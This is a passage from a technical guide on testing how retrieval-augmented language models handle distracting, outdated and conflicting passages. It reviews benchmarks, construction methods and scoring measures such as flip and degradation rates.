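These passages were less distracting on average than ordinary search results, but some were very distracting. For example, the listed answer to a question about when a car first had an airbag is the 1970s. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 1987 after the modified search found a passage about the Porsche 944 Turbo, which that year became the first car with driver and passenger airbags as standard equipment.

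### The same record from another year

In company and government files, a realistic distractor is often an almost identical document from another period. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports such a test by the AI company Seekr, which used 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. The table shows the number of correct answers, calculated from the reported percentages.

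| Model | Correct statement only | With similar statements from other years |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74 | 70 |

Adding injected passages to the gold passages caused a net loss of eight correct answers for Llama and four for Qwen, so the result for Qwen alone is weak evidence. Seekr also traced which source shaped each answer and found cases where a model had the correct statement but appeared to use another one.

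When the system had to search all the statements itself, accuracy fell to 37.1% for Llama and 30.4% for Qwen. These figures exclude questions the models declined to answer, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. Seekr attributes most of this further fall to the search picking the wrong record. A test of the complete system alone would not have shown that the models handled the right document fairly well.

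*FinanceComplexQA* (2026) describes similar mistakes, which its researchers found by reading failed answers. Some systems retrieved text about the right company but from the wrong period, and others found the right table but read the wrong row. Financial statements from other years make good test material because they are genuine, accurate and easy to collect. However, they can be relevant to the question in a way that is easy to overlook. Annual statements often include the previous year's figures for comparison, so the 2024 statement may contain the right answer to a question about 2023.

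### Generated passages

Some collections contain no good distractor for a question, for example when only one document covers the topic. Amiraz and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of passage to fill such gaps.

| Type | What the passage does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Discusses something close to the question | Lincoln's eldest son was born in 1843. |
| Hypothetical | Describes a situation in which the answer would differ | For a question about fifth-anniversary gifts: Roman couples marked the day with a week-long hunting trip. |
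| Negation | Mentions a wrong answer and denies it | People wrongly believe that students pay no tax on their earnings. |
| Modal | Offers a wrong answer as a possibility | Builders may have used a sloping bank of earth to raise the Pyramids. |

On average, the modal passages were the most distracting of the four, and the related-topic passages were the least. Reranked search results were the best single source of distracting passages, but another method produced a more distracting passage for about 48% of the questions. A set of passages from several sources is therefore harder than a set from any one of them.

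A modal passage is a mild kind of conflicting passage because it suggests a different answer. Testers should report its results separately from those for irrelevant passages, because a model that gives some weight to "may have" is not making the same mistake as one that confuses Lincoln with his son. Negation passages also need care, because if a question has only two possible answers, denying the wrong one reveals the right one.

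Generated passages also don't always match the instructions in the prompt. One question asks who started the rhyme "roses are red, violets are blue", and the listed answer is Edmund Spenser. The negation passage denies that Chaucer wrote it, as intended, but also says that the earliest such verses came from medieval French poetry, particularly from Pierre de Ronsard. Llama-3.1-8B gave that answer. Testers should sort generated passages by their content rather than by the prompt that produced them.

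### Checking that a passage is irrelevant

Amiraz and colleagues discard a passage if a string search finds the listed answer in it, or if an entailment model classifies the passage as implying the statement "the answer to {question} is {answer}".

The string search alone misses answers written in a different form. A search for "February 12, 1809" doesn't find "12 February 1809" or "two days before Valentine's Day in 1809". The string search also discards some harmless passages. Charles Darwin was born on the same day as Lincoln, so a paragraph about Darwin's birth contains the exact answer but gives no evidence of when Lincoln was born. Wrongly discarding a passage does little damage unless the answers are very short. If the answer is "5", a search for that character will reject most passages that contain a date.

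Searching for the listed answer can also miss relevant passages. In the example about Julius Erving, the listed answer is New York City, but the background text that one model wrote from memory gives his birthplace as East Meadow, a suburb on Long Island. A search for "New York City" would not flag a passage that names only East Meadow, although that passage bears directly on the question.

Entailment models catch many rewordings, and a larger language model can catch more. Cuconasu and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the question, the listed answer and the passage, and asked it to judge whether the passage was relevant. Whatever the method, someone should read a sample of the passages it accepts.

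An answer left by mistake in a supposedly irrelevant passage makes a model look more robust than it is. Suppose a model would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly with truly irrelevant passages. If 10 of the passages contain the answer and the model uses all of them, it will get those 10 questions right and about 54 of the other 90, for a score of about 64.

The problem gets worse when testers select passages by their distracting effect. A model that finds the answer in a passage will not abstain, so the passage gets a high score. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidate passages contain an answer that the checks missed, and another 180 are hard distractors. A tester who keeps everything above 0.8 ends up with those 200 passages, and the share with missed answers rises from 2% to 10%. It is therefore best to repeat the check on the selected passages.

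If a model can't answer a question closed-book but answers it correctly when given a supposedly irrelevant passage, the passage may contain the answer. There are usually few enough of these wrong-to-right flips to check by hand.

Neither check looks for contradictions. The passage about Ronsard doesn't name Spenser or imply that he wrote the rhyme, so it counts as irrelevant. A tester who wants only irrelevant passages also needs to check whether each passage supports any other answer to the question.

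### How many passages, and in what mixture

*Magic Mushroom* is the most flexible benchmark for testing mixtures. It has 7,468 questions that need one fact and 3,925 that need several. Each prompt contains ten passages, and the tester chooses how many are gold and how many are noise, which comes in four kinds. The benchmark's names for these kinds differ from the terms used so far.

| Name in *Magic Mushroom* | How the team made it | Closest term here |
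|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Passages for a different question | Random text |
| Inconsequential | Paragraphs near the gold passage | Same-topic irrelevant passage |
| Low quality | Related text with false details, little information or broken formatting | Flawed same-topic passage |
| Distracting | The gold passage with the answer replaced by a wrong one | Conflicting passage |

The next table shows correctness scores on the single-fact questions as a mixture of noise replaced the gold passages. GPT-4 graded the answers and gave partial credit.

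| Model | No passages | 0% noise | 50% noise | 70% noise | 90% noise | 100% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 84.1 | 73.9 | 59.9 | 44.9 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.8 | 81.9 | 75.0 | 68.3 | 58.8 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.2 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 74.2 | 52.2 | 14.2 |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe 50% noise as a critical threshold, after which performance collapses. That threshold depends on their mixture of noise, which includes conflicting passages, meaning ones that state a wrong answer. When the team used one kind of noise at a time and left out conflicting passages, performance didn't fall steeply until around 90%. Most of the models' poor performance between 50% and 90% noise therefore seems to come from conflicting passages, perhaps because they begin to compete with fewer and fewer gold ones.

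The gold passages in this benchmark also reword one another. At 50% noise, the right answer appears in the prompt five times in slightly different wording, which makes it easier to find than in most real search results. The 90% condition, with one gold passage among ten, is probably closer to ordinary use.

When given only noise passages, all three models scored far below their scores without passages. Part of this drop may come from the instruction to answer from the documents, which the closed-book prompt did not include.

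The mix of noise types can matter more than the amount of noise. Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.8 in one simulated setting and 75.2 in another with a different mix, though gold passages made up 30% of the prompt in both. The types of noise returned by real searches also varied with the subject and the search method, so a mix copied from a published benchmark may be wrong for a particular product. Testers can label a few hundred results from their own search system and use the same proportions in the test.

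Adding more passages of the same kind has a less consistent effect. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of related passages from one to three, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of switching to the wrong answer rose from 22.5% to 27.4% on one dataset and stayed at about 12% on another. Adding a single passage that supported the model's own answer had a much larger effect, cutting the rate on the first dataset to 1.7% with one related passage and to 5.5% with three.

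A test of a finished product should use as many passages as the product does. One injected passage is better for finding out why a model fails, because the tester then knows which passage the wrong answer came from.

### Where to put the passage

Models tend to give more weight to text at the beginning and end of a prompt than to text in the middle. Most work on this bias measured how the position of the gold passage affects whether a model uses it. Cuconasu and colleagues showed that the same bias affects distractors. They placed one hard distractor among four weak ones and moved it through the five positions. The distracting effect of the whole set was 36% to 44% when the hard distractor was first or last, and 28% to 34% when it was in between.

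They then added a gold passage and measured Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy. Averaged over the three gold positions that allow a direct comparison, accuracy was 79.9% with only weak distractors. It fell to 73.8% with the hard distractor in the middle and 72.5% with it last, next to the question. A hard distractor in the prompt therefore lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and moving it to the worst position lowered it by about 1 more.

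Position mattered little when the team used real search results. For four models, they compared the original ranking, the reverse ranking, a random order and two orders designed around the model's preferred positions. None of the other orders gave significantly different results from the random one, probably because gold passages and hard distractors both rank near the top, so an order that favors one also favors the other. Position effects also differ by model. In *Magic Mushroom*, Qwen2.5-7B was worse at using documents in the middle, while the order made no difference to Llama-3.1-8B.

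Testers still have to control for passage position, because an effect of 1 or 2 points can be as large as the difference between two models. With one gold and one injected passage, they can run both orders and average the results, as Amiraz and colleagues did. With more passages, they can shuffle each prompt once and use the same order for every model.

### Question format

The same passages can also do more harm in one question format than in another. Wu and colleagues gave each model three related passages and one that supported the model's own answer, then asked each question in three formats. The table shows how often the models gave or accepted the wrong answer on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

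| Model | Multiple choice | True or false | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.4% | 20.4% | 14.1% |

Free answers were the most robust format for both models on both datasets. Multiple choice was not always the worst, since on the second dataset GPT-3.5 Turbo made more mistakes with true-or-false questions (2.9%) than with multiple choice (1.6%).

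In the multiple-choice version, the wrong answer from the passage was always one of the options. Most multiple-choice benchmarks have fixed options, so testers should record whether each passage supports one of them. When testing a product that writes free-form answers, they should remove the options.

### Typical passages or the worst ones

A tester can sample passages that a search system returns or look for the passage that lowers the model's score the most. This choice can change the result substantially. In Jia and Liang's experiment, the most harmful sentences lowered F1 by about 10 points more than random ones did.

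Sampling is the better way to estimate how often distractors will mislead a model in use. But many sampled passages will be easy, so a small test may contain too few failures to compare two models. Searching for the worst case finds more failures with fewer questions and can reveal a weakness that a sample would miss, but its score doesn't show how often users will meet such passages. Hard distractors are common, though, given that most questions in Cuconasu and colleagues' test had one in the top ten retrieved passages.

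Searching for the worst case can also make a comparison unfair. If the tester picks the passages that mislead one model and then gives them to two models, the first will look less robust even if both are equally robust. The tester can avoid this by using a third model to select the passages. A search also selects some passages only because the model happened to answer wrongly, so the tester should discard the answers from the search and run the selected passages again.

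For most purposes, the main score should come from a random sample of the product's own search results, with the answers removed. A smaller set of the hardest passages is also useful for finding failures, as long as testers report the two scores separately and explain how they chose each set.

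## Building passages that contradict the right answer

A model that changes its answer after reading a credible source may be behaving sensibly, since looking things up is pointless if it can never change the answer. Testers who use conflicting passages therefore need to state why the model should reject each one. Without that reason, they can't tell a model that accepts whatever it reads from one that weighs evidence well.

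### When following a passage is an error

Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to a claim, and a source that is right 90% of the time contradicts it. If the source's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the probability that the claim is true and the source is wrong is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The probability that the claim is false and the source is right is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The model should switch its answer to "false", because that is more than twice as likely as "true". If the source is right only 70% of the time, the probabilities are 0.24 and 0.14, and the model should keep its answer. In this simple case, the model should switch whenever the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence.

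*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a source's reliability is enough to decide whether a model should follow it only under narrow assumptions, one of which is that the source's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong answers. A source that repeats a popular myth breaks this assumption. The same work found that a model can check a suggested answer, explicitly reject it, and still let it determine the final answer, which is an error however credible the source is.

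*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) shows how much a source's stated credibility can change a test result. Its multiple-choice prompts attributed a wrong answer to a source with a stated accuracy of 20%, 50% or 90%. The table shows how often four models adopted the wrong answer.

| Model | Source "20% reliable" | Source "50% reliable" | Source "90% reliable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
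| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma would rank as the most robust of the four if a tester used only the 20% label, but last if the tester used only the 90% label. Gemma's 58.6% isn't clearly a fault, because a source that is right nine times in ten is good evidence, and the paper says these results don't establish excessive deference. Qwen's results are harder to defend because it adopted the wrong answer about as often from a source that was usually wrong as from one that was usually right.

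*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that every model it tested preferred information with a named source to information without one, so testers should give every passage the same kind of label or vary the labels on purpose. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark that varies the labels by attributing altered answers to real news sites with published reliability scores. Testers can then distinguish models that misjudge a site's reliability from those that judge it correctly but don't act on it.

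### Four possible right responses

| Right response | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the answer | The model has good grounds for its answer, and the passage is false, outdated or about something else | A passage says Lincoln was born in 1811 |
| Follow the passage | The passage is better informed than the model, or the prompt asks for the passage's answer | A recent article names a company's new chief executive |
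| Report the conflict | Credible sources disagree and nothing in the prompt settles the matter | Studies disagree about whether fasting helps people with diabetes |
| Abstain | The model doesn't know, and the passage isn't good enough to rely on | An anonymous post is the only source for a drug's maximum dose |

When passages disagree, the right response depends on why they disagree. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, had experts read the Google results for 458 queries and classify any disagreement. If the answers are compatible, the model should combine them. If the topic is contested, it should summarize the views neutrally. It should prefer recent information to outdated information and ignore sources that are wrong.

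With an ordinary prompt, the tested models responded in the expected way 59% to 68% of the time, although they included the correct answer in about 90% of the cases that had one. When the prompt named the type of conflict, the rate of expected responses rose to 88% to 91%. Responses on contested topics improved the most. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning responded as expected on 36% of them with the ordinary prompt and 88% when the prompt named the conflict type.

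These scores depend heavily on the grader. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the experiment in October 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, which had scored 65.7% with the ordinary prompt in the original study, scored 87.9%. Khatri and colleagues say that their model graded more leniently, though the hosted model may also have changed. Scores for handling conflicts are therefore comparable only when they come from the same grader with the same instructions.

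Some benchmarks give credit only to answers that report a conflict. In an example from *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a memo schedules an event for October 28 and a website notice says the event has moved to October 29. An answer that gives only the memo's date scores 0, and one that describes the disagreement scores 1. But by Cattan and colleagues' rules, the memo is outdated, so an answer that gives only the new date would also be right, and a grader that requires answers to report the conflict could mark it wrong.

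Testers who reward such reports also need to define what counts as a conflict. The grading prompt in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) defines conflicts as direct contradictions on a core fact, significantly different numbers or dates, and opposing conclusions. Differences in wording or level of detail don't count, so "April 1912" and "April 10, 1912" are not in conflict.

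### Replacing the answer in a true passage

The easiest way to make a conflicting passage is to take a gold passage and replace the answer. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated this for answers that are people, dates, numbers, organizations or places. In one passage, the United States declares war on Germany on April 6, 1917. Their program changes every "Germany" to "Taiwan", so the passage gives a wrong answer to the question of whom the US fought in World War I.

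For a question about who meets people at the gates of heaven, the program can replace the answer, Saint Peter, with a person from another question (Mary Quant), a person of a chosen level of fame (John Wayne) or something that isn't a person (the United Nations). It can also use another name for the same person, such as Simon Peter.

That last option, the "Simon Peter" version, is a useful control because it edits the passage without creating a conflict, so any extra errors it causes are due to the editing. Replacing a word can damage a passage's grammar, which can lower scores by itself, as *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) points out. Human graders found the answer grammatical in 98% of the original passages, but in only 84% of passages where it was replaced with an answer of the same type from another question.

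Longpre and colleagues used these passages as a reading test, as Basmov and colleagues did with their false facts, so "Taiwan" was the right answer. Their main measure is the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model answers "Germany" to 20 questions of this kind and "Taiwan" to 50, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or 29%. Longpre and colleagues wanted a low ratio, so a tester who reuses their passages in an injection test has to change both the scoring and the instruction.

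The model can reject "Taiwan" because it knows the war well. It may not know an obscure fact well enough to reject a substitute, but the tester can give it a reason to do so by leaving other passages unaltered. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) varied the share of altered passages. When a quarter were altered, the model gave the original answer to 67% of the questions and the substitute to 10%. When three-quarters were altered, those figures were 22% and 49%. A model with no other evidence can reasonably follow the majority of passages, so giving the substitute is clearly an error only when a quarter are altered.

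In the most lopsided version, Khatri and colleagues took 96 queries whose search results agreed and had a language model rewrite one result to state a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 52% of the altered sets of results as containing misinformation, compared with 3% before the change. This measures whether the model notices a false source, not whether it answers correctly.

### Altering a value by degrees

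Replacing the answer once shows whether a model rejects one particular error. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) created a series of wrong answers for each of 1,294 questions in *ClashEval*. They multiplied drug doses, sports records and figures in the news by ten factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years backward and forward. They changed names slightly, significantly and comically, so "Bob Green" became "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" and "Blob Lawnface".

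One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation linked to psychiatric disorders. The listed answer is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a passage, but when it was given one, its answer depended on the dose stated there.

| Dose in the passage | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20 |
| 12 | 20 |
| 30 (unaltered) | 30 |
| 45 | 45 |
| 300 | 20 |

GPT-4o rejected the most extreme doses but accepted one that was 50% too high. When it rejected a false passage, its own answer was also wrong.

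Across the benchmark, models adopted a passage's value less often the further it was from their own answer. They also adopted it less often when they had given their own answer a high probability, as the rule about confidence and reliability recommends. GPT-4o adopted the false value on 61% of the questions it had answered correctly without a passage, and Claude Opus did so on 31%. *ClashEval* also reports exactly half these figures as "context bias", because that measure gives equal weight to cases where the passage is right and the model is wrong. Figures quoted from the paper may therefore be either version.

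Wu, Wu and Zou count following a false passage as an error, but their results show why models do it. GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions correctly without a passage and 94% with an accurate one. On news questions, its accuracy rose from 9% to 97%. A model that relies on passages will do well in ordinary use if most of them are accurate. In *ClashEval*, up to ten of every eleven versions of a passage are false, and the models aren't told this in the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that the rates don't describe ordinary use. The models also date from 2024, so the test's design is now more useful than its scores.

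The answer key needs checking before anyone alters it. In one example, *ClashEval* lists 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for the men's 10,000 meters in speed skating, a race that takes over 12 minutes. GPT-4o adopted the most heavily altered time, 8 minutes and 10 seconds, and *ClashEval* scored this as an error although it is closer to the truth than the listed answer.

### Outdated facts

A model has a reason to reject an outdated passage if it can tell that the passage is old. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected such passages by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia. Their program found sentences that had changed between copies, and a small model trained on 2,000 hand-checked pairs removed purely stylistic changes. A larger model then wrote questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. The resulting dataset has 96,124 questions, and both versions of each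 passage are real Wikipedia text.

The prompt includes today's date and the date each document last changed, with an instruction to prefer the most current information. Giving the outdated answer is therefore a clear error when the current passage is also present. Ouyang and colleagues score a correct answer as 1, an admission of uncertainty as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. Adding outdated passages lowered the scores of mainstream models by at least 20%, even when the search had also found the current information. One score fell to −2.77%, meaning wrong answers outnumbered correct ones.

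Models may make little use of a date listed next to a document. When Khatri and colleagues removed the publication dates from search results, Gemini 3.8 Flash was almost as good at identifying types of conflict, including outdated information. They suggest that models rely on cues in the text itself, such as "former" or "as of". A tester can put the date in the passage's first sentence to give the model a fair chance of using it.

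Outdated facts are hard to collect from live searches because search engines favor current pages. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) therefore adds 78 cases from Wikipedia's revision history to its benchmark of 736 examples. These make up about half of the benchmark's outdated-information cases. The benchmark also has 128 questions that the model should refuse to answer, so a model can't do well by always choosing one of the passages.

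### Natural misinformation

Edited passages may not resemble the false claims that people actually write. Such claims are rare in ordinary search results, and Cattan and colleagues found misinformation in only 5 of their 458 sets. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for misinformation in political discussions on Reddit. Their dataset, RAGuard, contains 16,331 Reddit posts and 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, each with a verdict from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

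GPT-4 judged each claim with one post in the prompt, and the post was labeled "misleading" if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. The dataset lists one claim about insulin for people on Medicare as true. A post labeled misleading for that claim begins "My dad is spending $700/mo on insulin", though the post may be entirely accurate about one person.

The models then judged whether each claim was true or false. The prompt warned them that the posts might be irrelevant or incorrect.

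| Model | No posts | Top search result | Top five results | One misleading post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 56.7% | 57.6% | 30.6% |

Every model did worse with posts than without them. With ordinary search results, scores fell by 1 to 6 points. Scores in the last column are much lower, partly because it includes only posts that had already misled GPT-4. The scores without posts also appear to cover all the claims, while only 788 claims have a misleading post, and those claims may be harder to judge even without one. A fair baseline would be the models' scores on the same 788 claims with no post.

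The verdicts also add some noise, because the team reduced PolitiFact's six-point scale, which includes "half true", to true or false. A post that is correct about part of a half-true claim could therefore count as misleading.

### Conflicting search results

A tester can also write questions that bring up conflicting pages in a real search, instead of writing the passages. Pham and colleagues did this for SealQA. For each of its 254 questions, they recorded whether the expected Google results mix correct and misleading answers or contain no correct answer. They revised each question until several models failed it repeatedly. Six researchers worked on the benchmark for eight months, so this takes the most labor of these methods.

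It is also the hardest. In 2025, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 63.8% of the questions correctly with search and 37.8% without it. On the 111 hardest questions, it scored 43.2% with search and 15.3% without. The benchmark was already public by then, so GPT-5 may have seen some answers in training or found them online. Five graduate-level researchers with unlimited access to Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions. When they received five pages per question, one with the right answer and four with conflicting or misleading information, their average rose only to 50.4%.

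A low score on SealQA doesn't show that conflicting pages misled the model. Even with only the gold passages, GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% and o3-mini 56.7%, because many of the questions also require counting, calculation or reading charts. Pham and colleagues conclude that unhelpful results do more harm than conflicting ones, but DeepSeek-R1 lost about 12 points with unhelpful results and 11 with conflicting ones. Most of the difference between its final scores in the two cases existed before it saw any results.

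Live search results change from day to day, so a tester comparing two models has to save the pages and give both models the same set. SealQA includes a saved version with one gold document and up to 50 distracting ones per question. When the gold document came first, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% with 12 distracting documents to 3.9% with 30.

### True passages that answer a neighboring question

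All the constructions so far depend on a judgment about what the model should trust. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using true passages that answer a slightly different question. For example, one question asks how many new academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024. The answer is 123, but the added passage says that 108 joined in 2023. A model that answers 108 is wrong even if the source is reliable, because the passage gives no evidence about 2024.

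Strictly speaking, this is a distracting passage and not a conflicting one, but it does the same job in a test.

The team makes the passages in five steps:

1. GPT-5.4 receives the question and its answer, and proposes three ways to change the question. It can narrow the scope, shift a date by one, reverse a relationship or ask for a different attribute of the same thing.
2. For each plan, the model writes a new question with a single change in meaning and a different answer. It keeps the other details, so that a search for the original question will also find the passage.
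3. A separate check accepts the new question only if evidence supports its answer, the original answer no longer fits, and the question is unambiguous. If a draft fails, the model gets feedback and up to two more attempts.
4. The model writes ten search results for the new question, each with a title, a snippet and a full page. The question's wording varies, but the answer stays the same. The team discards any page that leaves out the detail that makes the question different, such as the year 2023.
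5. The program mixes these pages with the real search results, ranks them all by similarity to the search query, and shows the top ten.

For web searches, the team simulated the last step instead of publishing the pages, because real pages about benchmark questions could contaminate later tests.

Three people then checked 40 of the new questions. In all 40, the new answer was wrong for the original question. They could confirm that the new answer was right for the new question in only 34, so about 15% of the passages may contain false statements even though they passed the automatic check.

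The team tested three search agents, models that run their own searches and open pages over many steps. Each agent answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, three times with the added pages and three times without. Xbench, GAIA and BrowseComp+ mainly require searching. The fourth, HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), has expert-level academic questions.

| Agent | Benchmark | Accuracy without added pages | Accuracy with added pages | Adoption rate |
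|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Xbench | 69.3% | 52.0% | 27.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | GAIA | 66.0% | 57.3% | 17.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | BrowseComp+ | 27.0% | 19.3% | 36.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | HLE | 28.7% | 26.7% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | Xbench | 65.0% | 52.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | GAIA | 59.0% | 53.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | BrowseComp+ | 31.7% | 22.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | HLE | 30.7% | 24.3% | 15.0% |
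| Gemini 3 Flash | Xbench | 74.3% | 71.0% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GAIA | 62.3% | 57.0% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | BrowseComp+ | 43.0% | 52.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | HLE | 46.7% | 44.7% | 13.7% |

Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by 17.3 points at most. Six of the eleven falls are statistically distinguishable from zero, and none of those six is Gemini's. The evidence that true but misapplied passages lower accuracy is therefore good for Tongyi and GPT-5 mini but weak for Gemini.

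Adoption rates are higher than the drops in accuracy in most rows because agents also gave the neighboring answer on questions they were already getting wrong. The main results don't include how often agents gave that answer without the added pages. Agents can easily confuse one year with the next without those pages, so some adoptions may be mistakes they would have made anyway.

Gemini and Tongyi had similar accuracy on Xbench without the added pages, but with them Tongyi lost 17 points and Gemini lost 3. In a sample of one run per question, the added results appeared in every search session for both agents. Tongyi opened at least one of the added pages in 74 of 100 runs, while Gemini did so in 2. Much of Gemini's robustness may therefore come from how it selects which pages to open.

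The rise from 43.0% to 52.3% on BrowseComp+ is also statistically significant. True information about a related question can be a useful clue. For example, one question asks for the protagonist of a game that a certain company adapted for an early console. Without the added pages, Gemini picked the wrong game. The neighboring question asks for the name of the game, so the added page supplied it (*Venture*). Gemini then found the protagonist, Winky.

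A passage can also cause a wrong answer that it doesn't contain. When asked for the database number of a chemical, Tongyi processed a page that gave a molecular weight of 325.8 and correctly classified this as the wrong kind of number. It then searched for a compound with that weight and output that compound's database number, which was wrong.

Repeating one wrong answer seems to do more harm than offering several. Tongyi's accuracy was 49.5% with ten pages that all gave the same neighboring answer and 73.0% with ten pages spread over several neighboring questions. Results for position and format are less certain. Tongyi adopted the neighboring answer 15% of the time when it appeared late in the search and 9% when it appeared early, but the difference is only six questions.

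The team also tried a simple defense on GPT-5 mini. They added an instruction to keep the original question fixed, identify exactly what each piece of evidence supports, and use the answer to a related question only to guide further searching. On 100 Xbench questions, this cut adoption from 20.7% to 14.3%, a reduction of 6.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 12.0).

Accuracy with the added pages rose by only 1.7 points, from 52.0% to 53.7%. Adoption fell by 6.4 points, so the share of other wrong answers must have grown, from 27.3% to 32.0%. The instruction mostly replaced the neighboring answer with different mistakes. Reporting only the adoption rate would overstate the instruction's benefit.

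### Choosing a construction

The choice depends on what the tester wants to find out, and on whether the model has a fair way to recognize the problem.

| What the tester wants to know | Construction | Reason to reject the passage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model apply true facts to the wrong question? | Neighboring question | It answers something else | The passage may help |
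| Does the model keep well-known facts? | Replaced answer | The model reliably knows better | Editing can damage the text |
| How large must an error be before the model rejects it? | Value altered by degrees | The value is implausible | Small errors may be reasonable to accept |
| Does the model prefer current information? | Outdated fact | A newer passage is present | The model has to notice the dates |
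| Can the model handle false claims that people really write? | Natural misinformation | Better evidence contradicts it | Labels are unreliable |
| Does a complete search product cope with disagreement? | Conflicting search results | A checked source settles the question | Costly, and results change |

A tester can then proceed as follows:

1. Write down the right response and the reason for it before making any passages. The reason has to be something the model could know from the prompt or from training, so "the answer key disagrees" doesn't count.
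2. If there is no such reason, use a neighboring question. For Lincoln's date of birth, the passage could give his wife's.
3. Add questions on which the model is wrong closed-book and the passage is right, to catch models that ignore every passage.
4. Keep the source labels, length and writing style the same for true and false passages, so that the model can't recognize the false ones by their appearance.
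5. Have people read at least 40 of the finished items and decide on the right response without seeing the intended one. Even if they agree with the tester on all 40, up to about 7% of the full set could still be faulty.
6. Run a small pilot and read the answers that match the passage. If a careful person with the same prompt would have given many of them, change the passages or the scoring.

For a first test, neighboring questions are usually the best choice, because the tester doesn't have to decide how much the model should trust the source. If the product's documents change over time, their outdated versions are a good second set. The tester can rank the passages in either set with the distracting-effect measure to find the most tempting ones.

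## Scoring the test question by question

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without a passage. With one, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong and 8 of the other 20 right, for a total of 78. The passages changed the result on 18 questions, but a tester who compares only the totals will report a drop of 2 points and may conclude that the passages hardly matter.

| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage | Total |
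|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong without it | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

A tester can calculate several rates from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net change in accuracy | (8 − 10) / 100 | −2 points |
| Flip rate | (10 + 8) / 100 | 18% |
| Degradation rate | 10 / 80 | 12.5% |

The degradation rate matters most to someone who already relies on the model's right answers, because one in eight of them is now wrong. The 8 answers that changed from wrong to right are to other questions, so they don't correct these errors.

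The flip rate is calculated over all questions and the degradation rate only over those the model first answered correctly, so comparing them means little. On a 100-question test, a model that starts with 20 right answers, loses 10 and gains none has a flip rate of 10% and a degradation rate of 50%.

*Lazy Grounding* showed that the adoption rate also needs a baseline. Testers should subtract the share of questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer without the passage.

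In *StabilityBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculated degradation and flip rates for models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families. They added several kinds of text, including wrong answers, the question "Are you sure?" and what they call context injections, which are remarks on a problem's subject that don't help to solve it. For example, a competition problem about making change with a greedy algorithm follows a remark that this algorithm often fails with unusual sets of coins.

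Context injection did the most harm on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where the degradation rate was 27.2%. On StrongReject, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, the rate did not exceed 10%. The HealthBench result depends on a model that grades each answer against a list of criteria, and on the rule that a grade must change by more than 0.3 to count as a flip. It also comes from just 100 questions. One of the two mathematics benchmarks has only 15 questions, so each one accounts for almost 7 points of accuracy.

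Kondrup and colleagues averaged their results over five runs but report no flip rate for asking the original questions again. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much of the 27.2% is due to the added text. Averaging doesn't solve this, because chance adds flips to every run.

### Flips without any passage

A language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the tokens' probabilities, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. If it answers a question correctly with probability p, two separate runs will disagree about that question with this probability:

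chance of a flip = 2p(1 − p)

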